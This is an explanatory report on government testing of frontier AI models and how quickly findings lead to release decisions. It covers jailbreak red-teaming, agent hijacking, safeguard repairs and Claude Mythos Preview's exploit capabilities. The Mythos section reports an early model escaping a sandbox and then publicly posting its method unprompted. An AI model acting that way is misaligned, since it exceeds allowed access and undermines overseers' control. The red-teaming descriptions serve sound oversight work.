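# Government evaluation of frontier AI models and the speed of deployment decisions

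## Who tests frontier models, who decides on release, and where the time goes

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a handful of companies build them. The skills that make these models useful to programmers and chemists can also help someone break into a hospital's network or make a poison. The United States and Britain each run a small government body that tests models for this risk, often before the public can use them. Their main tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can help with or carry out seriously harmful tasks, such as cyberattacks or weapons development.

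A test result protects people only if someone acts on it through a deployment decision, which is a choice to release the model, release it to some users, add safeguards first, hold it back, or withdraw it after release. Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model, such as trained refusals and classifiers that block requests. The finding-to-decision time runs from the first evidence of a dangerous capability or a failing safeguard to the deployment decision based on that evidence. During this time, users go without a possibly harmless product if the model has not launched, or still have access to a possibly dangerous one if it has.

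### The testers and their powers

In the United States, frontier models are tested by a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The unit began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mandate. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the renamed center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

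CAISI can test only the models that companies choose to hand over, and it cannot forbid a release. President Trump kept to that approach in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which lets agencies ask for up to 30 days with a model that has advanced cyber capability before other chosen organisations receive it. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 10 November 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a stricter bill, the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and, in general, to carry out its recommendations before deploying. A developer could still go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

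The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for the British government. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so a worrying result can reach senior people in government quickly. The institute has less power over the companies, because it is not a regulator and cannot veto a release. It has access to their models before release and describes its role in their safety decisions as support.

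The developer, then, normally decides, and the government tester is an adviser whom the developer has agreed to hear.

### The agreements, and CAISI's standing today

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, because if a model refuses every dangerous request, evaluators learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through an interagency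 group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does this work, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the figure at about $15 million by counting part of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP also estimates that the full cost of a technical employee is about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and no computing. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs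 closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Pay is only one obstacle to hiring. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, calls that a fraction of what industry offers. It also points out that no statute authorises CAISI, which helps explain how a commerce secretary could remake it by announcement.

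CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was acting head. CAISI still had no permanent head in November. In June, the press reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. According to the Associated Press, publication had not resumed by November, though one partner, the company Scale, still publishes. It released DualChem, a benchmark for assessing the chemistry risks of AI models, on 28 October, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The halt in publication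 need not delay private warnings to developers, but it prevents outsiders from learning how long those warnings took.

### How an evaluation works

To assess the risk of cyberattacks, for example, testers first choose a question that a test can answer, such as whether the model can break into a simulated company network without human help, and decide what level of success would matter. Developers often set such a level in advance as a capability threshold, the point at which stronger safeguards or limits on release are supposed to apply. The testers then build realistic tasks and a way to score each one.

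Next, testers connect the model to scaffolding, which is software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. Poor scaffolding makes a strong model look weak, so testers have to try different set-ups before they can say what the model can do. They run the tasks repeatedly, because a model may fail at one attempt and succeed at the next. They compare the scores with those of an older model or of people working without a model.

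Evaluators then have to read the model's work to interpret its score. A model may score high through brute-force guessing, or low because a question contained a mistake. IFP describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check for such problems. The final answer is even less reliable as a guide for agents, which are models that take many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, which a check of the booking alone would miss.

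Safeguards are tested separately. Testers use the model as a customer would get it and try jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past the safeguards. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, did this covertly in spring 2026 with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got usable information for planning an attack from each in less than 12 hours of testing, as MeriTalk reported in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, but a single success is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, though not to show how often. Finding nothing doesn't prove that the safeguards work, because the model may be incapable or the testers may have stopped too soon.

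### Where the days go

A model goes through seven steps between reaching the testers and a final decision: access, testing, analysis, clearance to share, decision, repair and retest.

**Access** requires lawyers to agree terms and engineers to set up accounts or secure machines. A classified test needs the model inside a classified network. Waiting for a late checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, also causes delay. Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model, but the last one may reach testers only a few days before the launch date. One agency's access also does not help another agency get it. According to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends American infrastructure, still could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

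Testing takes longest when the tasks have not been written yet or the necessary experts work elsewhere. Tests on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons need specialists from the Energy or Homeland Security departments. IFP expects a test suite to last many years before it needs major updates. That seems optimistic for any suite where new models soon solve every task.

**Analysis** is slow for the reason already given, the reading, and a unit of a few dozen people has few readers.

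**Clearance to share** can hold up a finished result. Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers, as the letter from the Office of Senator Budd notes. An engineer without a security clearance cannot read a classified finding about a model they helped build. Trade secrets can also restrict sharing, because testers who have seen a company's confidential material may need its consent before they brief another agency. Gottheimer argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and clearances to replace government review. The GAO case gives an idea of the delay. Tests in spring took under 12 hours per platform, and the report was dated 16 October but reached the public on 18 November, 33 days later. The four companies presumably knew the results before the public did, since they sent in written responses.

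A **decision** requires someone who has both the authority to make it and the finding. In Washington it is hard to say who should receive a CAISI result. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, describes an October 2026 plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited those two to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason for the move. A shorter route to the White House might speed up a warning, but critics fear it would also make it easier to soften one.

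**Repair** means retraining the model to refuse, adjusting a classifier, or disabling a feature. Engineers can start only when they can reproduce the failure, which requires the exact prompts. After the GAO tests, OpenAI asked where the details in the investigators' plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. A developer cannot tell what to fix without knowing which details came from its model.

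**Retesting** is the last step. A repaired model is a new checkpoint, so testers have to try the old jailbreak, variations on it and some of the earlier tasks, in case the repair has created another weakness. Each additional reviewer adds to the wait. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the NSA's benchmarking, because the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it. The Federation acknowledges that this would take time and resources, but considers the burden manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and staff.

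### What companies promise to tell governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers agreed to publish safety frameworks describing how they would find and limit catastrophic risks. They also agreed to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Some included a version of this sharing commitment in their own frameworks. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's baseline standard. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it would "aim to" share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Neither company named an office or set a deadline. Google DeepMind's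 wording also leaves the company to judge whether the risk is unmitigated, which is often what an outside test should determine.

A government would not learn from such a notice who at the company will act on it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive risk officer. The scores measure documents, and a company may behave better than its framework suggests, but a tester with an urgent finding has only the framework to go by.

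### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are made up. A developer gives a government tester a new model. Access takes 3 days, testing 10, analysis 5, clearance to share the results 3, repair 7 and retesting 4. The company's managers decide on the day a result reaches them, so the decision adds no time. On day 6, the third day of testing, the testers find a jailbreak that yields working attack code.

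If each step waits for the one before, the process takes 32 days. The developer hears of the jailbreak at the end of day 21, fifteen days after the testers found it. In an alternative scenario, the two sides have agreed beforehand what testers may pass on, they share results every evening, and repair starts while testing continues.

| Step | One after another | Results shared daily |
|---|---|---|
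| Access | days 1–3 | days 1–3 |
| Testing | days 4–13 | days 4–13 |
| Analysis | days 14–18 | days 4–13, as results come in |
| Clearance to share | days 19–21 | agreed beforehand |
| Repair | days 22–28 | days 7–13 |
| Retest | days 29–32 | days 14–17 |

The process now ends on day 17, 15 days earlier, and the time from finding to decision falls from 26 days to 11. The testers still have their full ten days. If the managers insist on a full analysis and formal clearance of the last results, they wait until day 21 and save 11 days. The saving also depends on how early the testers happen to find the jailbreak. If they had found it on the last day of testing, repair and retest would have run to day 24, and daily sharing would have saved 8 days.

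If engineers change the model while testers are still working on it, the early results apply to an outdated version. The two sides can freeze one copy for testing and repair another, but the retest must then be broader. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with access like an employee's, might find a jailbreak before the developer hands the model over for testing.

### When waiting pays

Should a developer wait for the end of a test at all? A simple rule compares what the wait may avert with what it costs. Let q be the chance that testing changes the decision, L the loss that the changed decision would avoid, and c the cost of each day of delay. Waiting d more days has an expected benefit of q times L and a cost of c times d. Hold the model, then, if

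qL > cd, or in other words if d < qL/c.

Take q = 0.05, L = $2 billion and c = $5 million. The expected benefit is $100 million, which equals the cost of waiting 20 days. Now apply the rule to the invented schedule, assuming the model is otherwise ready to launch on the first day. The 32-day process costs $160 million and the 21-day version costs $105 million, slightly more than the benefit, so a company that followed the rule would release without waiting for either. It would wait for the 17-day process, which costs $85 million, so the speed of an evaluation may determine whether companies wait for it.

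The limit depends heavily on the values chosen for q and L. It drops to 4 days if q is 0.01, and rises to 200 days if L is $20 billion. q also combines two unknowns, the chance that testers find something and the chance that managers act on it. The second is hard to estimate from frameworks that leave so much to discretion. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

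There is hardly any record of past disasters from which to estimate L. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and they list the likelihood and severity of harm, as well as the deployment decision itself, among the areas with open problems. L is smaller than the total damage a model might do, because some attackers would have managed with another model. Much of L also falls on people outside the developer. A developer that expected to bear a tenth of the $2 billion would, by the same arithmetic, wait 2 days where society would want 20.

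Even c, the cost of each day of delay, is not public, though a company ought to know its own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, but it gave no figure. It also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. The cost of each day also depends on when rivals launch. A staged release, in which a small group gets the model first, can reduce both the cost of delay and the exposure to harm, so companies seldom have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it entirely.

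These times are long compared with the time between new models now. From the first agreements in August 2024 to May 2026, CAISI carried out at least 40 evaluations, or about one every 15 days, including tests of models already on the market. At that rate, if each evaluation took 32 days from access to retest, about two would be in progress at any moment. If each took 17 days, about one would be.

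## Early government tests and joint work on safeguards, 2024–2025

In autumn 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and UK AISI jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. CAISI's agreements with the two companies were only months old. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the Sonnet results were the first the two institutes had shared from parallel pre-release testing. In 2025 the institutes also began looking for weaknesses in safeguards while company engineers fixed them.

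### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The institutes gave each company their first findings before the release and published them 28 days after it for Sonnet and 13 days after it for o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They did not test o1's safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the NSA and three other American agencies helped CAISI with the cyber and biology tests.

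Nobody has published how long the testers had. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) mention only a "limited period of access". CAISI almost certainly didn't start before it signed its agreement in August, so it had at most 82 days, and probably far fewer. Staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full set and wrote up the findings. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to improve their set-up again and run the full set a second time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

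| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" cyber tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

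Many of the differences are small. On CAISI's cyber challenges, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. Its cryptography ability was the only new capability that stood out. The summary gives o1's score on the British apprentice-level tasks as 36 per cent, but the technical report gives 46, which would put it level with the best comparison model. The Sonnet and o1 columns can't be compared, because the test or its set-up seems to have changed. The best comparison score on general reasoning rose from 35 per cent in the Sonnet column to 58 in the o1 column, although the only comparison model added was Sonnet, which had scored 47.

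In biology, CAISI found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice research questions. When given software tools for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about such sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. CAISI got past Sonnet's safeguards in most of its attempts using publicly known jailbreaks, and UK AISI could also get past them routinely. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version, so the tests did not measure what customers could have obtained from the public version.

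Neither summary mentions any change to a release. The institutes wrote that nobody should read the results as showing whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. The results also gave little reason to change a release, since both models performed roughly like others already on sale. The testers noted that earlier research had found the safeguards of other systems vulnerable too, so an attacker could have used those systems if Sonnet had been held back. In the podcast *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight, a former policy adviser at CAISI, would not discuss the institutes' own results. She said that testing in general had not, to her knowledge, found any added risk that might call for extreme precautions.

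Joint public reports did not become the norm. Raconteur, a business magazine, counted two detailed evaluations published by UK AISI, compared with 22 models whose results the institute had published only without naming them. UK AISI now publishes evaluations of single models under its own name, including one of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. Most of the public detail about the 2025 work comes from the companies.

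### What UK AISI learned about time and access

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tight timelines as a key challenge in the institute's first year. The institute responded by testing in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If they turn up something worrying or surprising, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks. A large jump in capability leads to full red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful behaviour from the model, and perhaps to trials that compare people working with and without it. This stage can take several weeks.

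If "several" means at least three, a model that goes through every tier needs five weeks or more. The scheme saves time on models that raise no concern, but full evaluation takes longer for models with more alarming early results. UK AISI called the tiers a work in progress and did not know how well a quick test could substitute for a thorough one.

To save time, the institute's staff designed and approved their experiments and drafted the report before they received the model. The institute was also considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar enough to the one due for release, though nobody had settled how similar it had to be.

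UK AISI wanted access to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the company's own testers about their results. For security, however, it restricted information by using code names for companies and tests and letting staff see only what they needed. It was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that touched on national security.

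### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a virtual computer for its user, on 17 July 2025. GPT-5 followed on 7 August. UK AISI had begun in May to attack the safeguards meant to keep both products from helping with biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the institute much of the access it had asked for the year before:

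- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its monitors, which are models that check conversations for dangerous content
- the ability to switch off individual defences, and accounts that OpenAI's systems would not ban

Teams from UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI addressed some with engineering changes to the product, some by correcting how it enforced its rules, and some by retraining its classifiers.

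OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on launch day, describes four rounds of testing and patching that uncovered seven universal attacks, methods that work for many different harmful requests. The first tests used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards, much like the proxy testing that UK AISI had proposed. By then, OpenAI had patched all seven attacks but had not yet given the testers the updated system, so at least part of the retest had to wait until after the release. The company does not say how long each repair took. If the rounds began no earlier than 1 May and ended by 17 July, each round of testing and repair took at most about 19 days on average.

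OpenAI was still patching a jailbreak when it launched GPT-5. UK AISI had found this jailbreak, which got past every layer of defence, along with several ways around the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the jailbreak "is being patched" and argues that anyone developing such an attack would have set off numerous warnings and been banned. According to OpenAI, UK AISI agreed that by the end of the work, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. The argument is fair for someone developing an attack, but weaker for someone copying a finished attack that the monitors miss.

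### The repair within one business day

OpenAI's best-known repair time comes from separate work by CAISI, on the security of ChatGPT agent's users. CAISI had early access to the product and went on testing it after launch. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session an agent was using. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made them useless. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got a working attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI wrote that CAISI reported this immediately and that the company fixed it within one business day. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* has OpenAI's engineers making the initial misjudgement, but OpenAI's own post attributes it to CAISI.)

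The one-business-day figure covers only these two vulnerabilities and is counted from the report. It is not public how long CAISI had known of them before it found a way to exploit them. OpenAI says the work took place in July, so if the repair was also made that month, customers used the vulnerable product for at most two weeks. The repair time has not been independently confirmed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI helped identify security issues, but it gives no repair time and refers readers to the companies' posts. One business day is plausible for a software flaw reported with a working demonstration, but there is no evidence that OpenAI repaired the biological safeguards as quickly.

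### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published its account of the joint work on 12 September 2025, the same day as OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before the launches of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept finding weaknesses after deployment. These classifiers are models that screen conversations for attempts to get past the safeguards. The company supplied models at every level of protection, from none to full, together with design documents and a list of known vulnerabilities. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew at once whether a change to an attack had helped. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases.

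Anthropic patched the attacks that hid instructions in the text and improved its detection of those that disguised the request. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in the design of the safeguards, so the company restructured them instead of blocking that single attack. A redesign presumably takes much longer than a patch, but Anthropic gives no dates for either.

In *Our 2025 year in review*, UK AISI's director summed up the year's work on biological safeguards with both companies as "dozens of vulnerabilities" (Beaumont, 2025).

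### A classifier for nuclear secrets

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, faced a harder problem of secrecy. The NNSA knows which questions a weapons builder would ask, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has the conversations in which such questions might appear, but owes its users privacy. The two nevertheless built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or policy. Anthropic describes the process:

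1. From April 2024, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
2. The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation is dangerous, and wrote it at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Starting from example prompts supplied by the NNSA, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
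5. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic refined the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic put the classifier to work on part of Claude's real traffic.

The work did not require the NNSA to see users' conversations or Anthropic to see the secrets behind the list. Anthropic announced the result on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

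In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were worrying, since missing 5.2 per cent of that share gives the 3.8 per cent overall error rate. A set of 300 prompts would then have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 or 4 per cent of harmless conversations could still, with some luck, flag none of those 80.

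This matters because real traffic is mostly harmless. If, hypothetically, 10 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear topics were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would catch nine or ten dangerous conversations and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Anthropic did see false alarms in use, for instance when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. To deal with them, it uses a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together and can recognise that people are discussing the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

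### Why repairs went faster than judgements

The NNSA tested Claude for a year before work on the classifier began, and the classifier then took about four months to develop. Similarly, OpenAI patched seven universal attacks in under three months while still unsure whether the model they targeted was dangerous.

An engineer who has the prompts for a jailbreak can confirm that it works by trying them, and can check a repair by trying them again. Judging whether a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, on tasks that are safe but realistic. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT agent, giving people without biology training two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one with ordinary search tools and one with the product. For one biological agent, the average score was 44.7 per cent with search tools and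 50.5 per cent with ChatGPT agent. For the other, the averages were 37.8 and 36.9 per cent. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller one.

OpenAI avoided the problem by treating both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as having reached its "High" capability threshold for biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that they had. This made strong safeguards a condition of release whether or not the models had reached the threshold, so testers could spend their time on whether those safeguards worked. The drawback is that a precautionary rating restricts some users, including biologists with legitimate questions, because of a danger that may not exist.

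An engineer can also patch a classifier in an afternoon without asking the board, whereas someone senior has to decide to hold back a product. Software companies have been taking reports of security flaws and fixing them for decades, and British officials have recommended a similar approach for AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. There was no comparable routine for handling a finding that a model was too capable.

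The comparison makes repairs look somewhat better than they are, since companies choose which repair times to publish and a patched safeguard can fail again. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives evidence of progress. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of harmful request. UK AISI had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In 2026 its red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

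### The dated chain

| Case | Who found what | Who was told | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI and UK AISI, before 22 Oct 2024: ordinary capability, weak safeguards; exact dates not public | Anthropic, before release; date not public | Anthropic released it on 22 Oct; person not public | No change on record |
| o1 | CAISI and UK AISI, before 5 Dec 2024: ordinary capability, some new skill in cryptography; exact dates not public | OpenAI, before release; date not public | OpenAI released it on 5 Dec; person not public | No change on record |
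| ChatGPT agent, biological safeguards | Government testers, May to July 2025: seven universal attacks | OpenAI's technical teams, about weekly | OpenAI released it on 17 July | OpenAI patched all seven by 17 July; separate repair dates not public |
| ChatGPT agent, user security | CAISI, July 2025, after release: two vulnerabilities; date not public | OpenAI, immediately, by its own account | Person not public; no withdrawal on record | OpenAI fixed both within one business day of the report, by its own account |
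| GPT-5 | UK AISI, by 7 Aug 2025: one jailbreak past all defences; date not public | OpenAI; date not public | OpenAI's safety advisory group judged the safeguards sufficient; release on 7 Aug | Repair unfinished at release; completion date not public |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and UK AISI, 2025, before and after release: several weaknesses; dates not public | Anthropic, daily in critical phases | Not public | Patches and one redesign; dates not public |
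| Nuclear classifier | NNSA, from April 2024; findings on capability not public | Anthropic received the list of signs after about a year | Anthropic deployed the classifier; person and date not public | Classifier running on part of Claude's traffic by 21 Aug 2025 |

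## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability finding and a restricted release

Government testers found weak safeguards in 2024 and 2025, and companies repaired some of them, but no finding about a model's abilities is publicly known to have kept it off the market in those years. Such a case came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at breaking into software, and said that it did not plan to release the model generally. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

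### What Anthropic found

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own hackers tested the new model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short prompt to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code, run the program and try attacks. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and then separate copies of the model worked on different files. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

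The model found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. When outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

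Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that the test left out some of the browser's defences and that nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than Opus 4.6 with those two flaws removed, but the 181 successes are more evidence that it can exploit the same flaws reliably than that it can exploit many different ones. In a broader test of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third of five levels of severity.

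The model gained this skill through general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than specific training, so Anthropic had reason to expect other developers' models to gain it too.

### From the first tests to the announcement

Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got the first version on 24 February. Internal use carried its own risks. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

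Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at the company, started testing the model that month while at a wedding in Bali, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. In early March he showed a crowd of security experts in San Francisco the flaws he had used Anthropic's AI to find. Two days later he wrote to colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet," according to *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine separate flaws into complete attacks.

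The announcement came 42 days after the first internal release. Anthropic has not published who made the decision or when. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so it was probably sharing it with them by mid or late March.

Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for leaving out hacking as a major category when it rewrote the policy in February, although it already knew about the model by then. He also considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic had deliberately moved the problem to Glasswing. In either case, managers chose to hold the model back without a capability threshold for hacking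 that required it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *"I take responsibility"*. The closest match is the 105 days between the internal release in February and 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a more restricted model of the same class. Only 63 days passed between the April announcement and that launch.

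### Who in government heard, and who got the model

Anthropic briefed senior American officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities before the limited release, a company official told Bloomberg (republished in The Straits Times as *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI tool*). The exact dates are not public. According to Claw Times, an obscure site relaying an Axios report of 29 March, Anthropic was privately warning officials by that date, three days after a leak revealed the model's existence. If that is right, the government had at least nine days' notice before the release.

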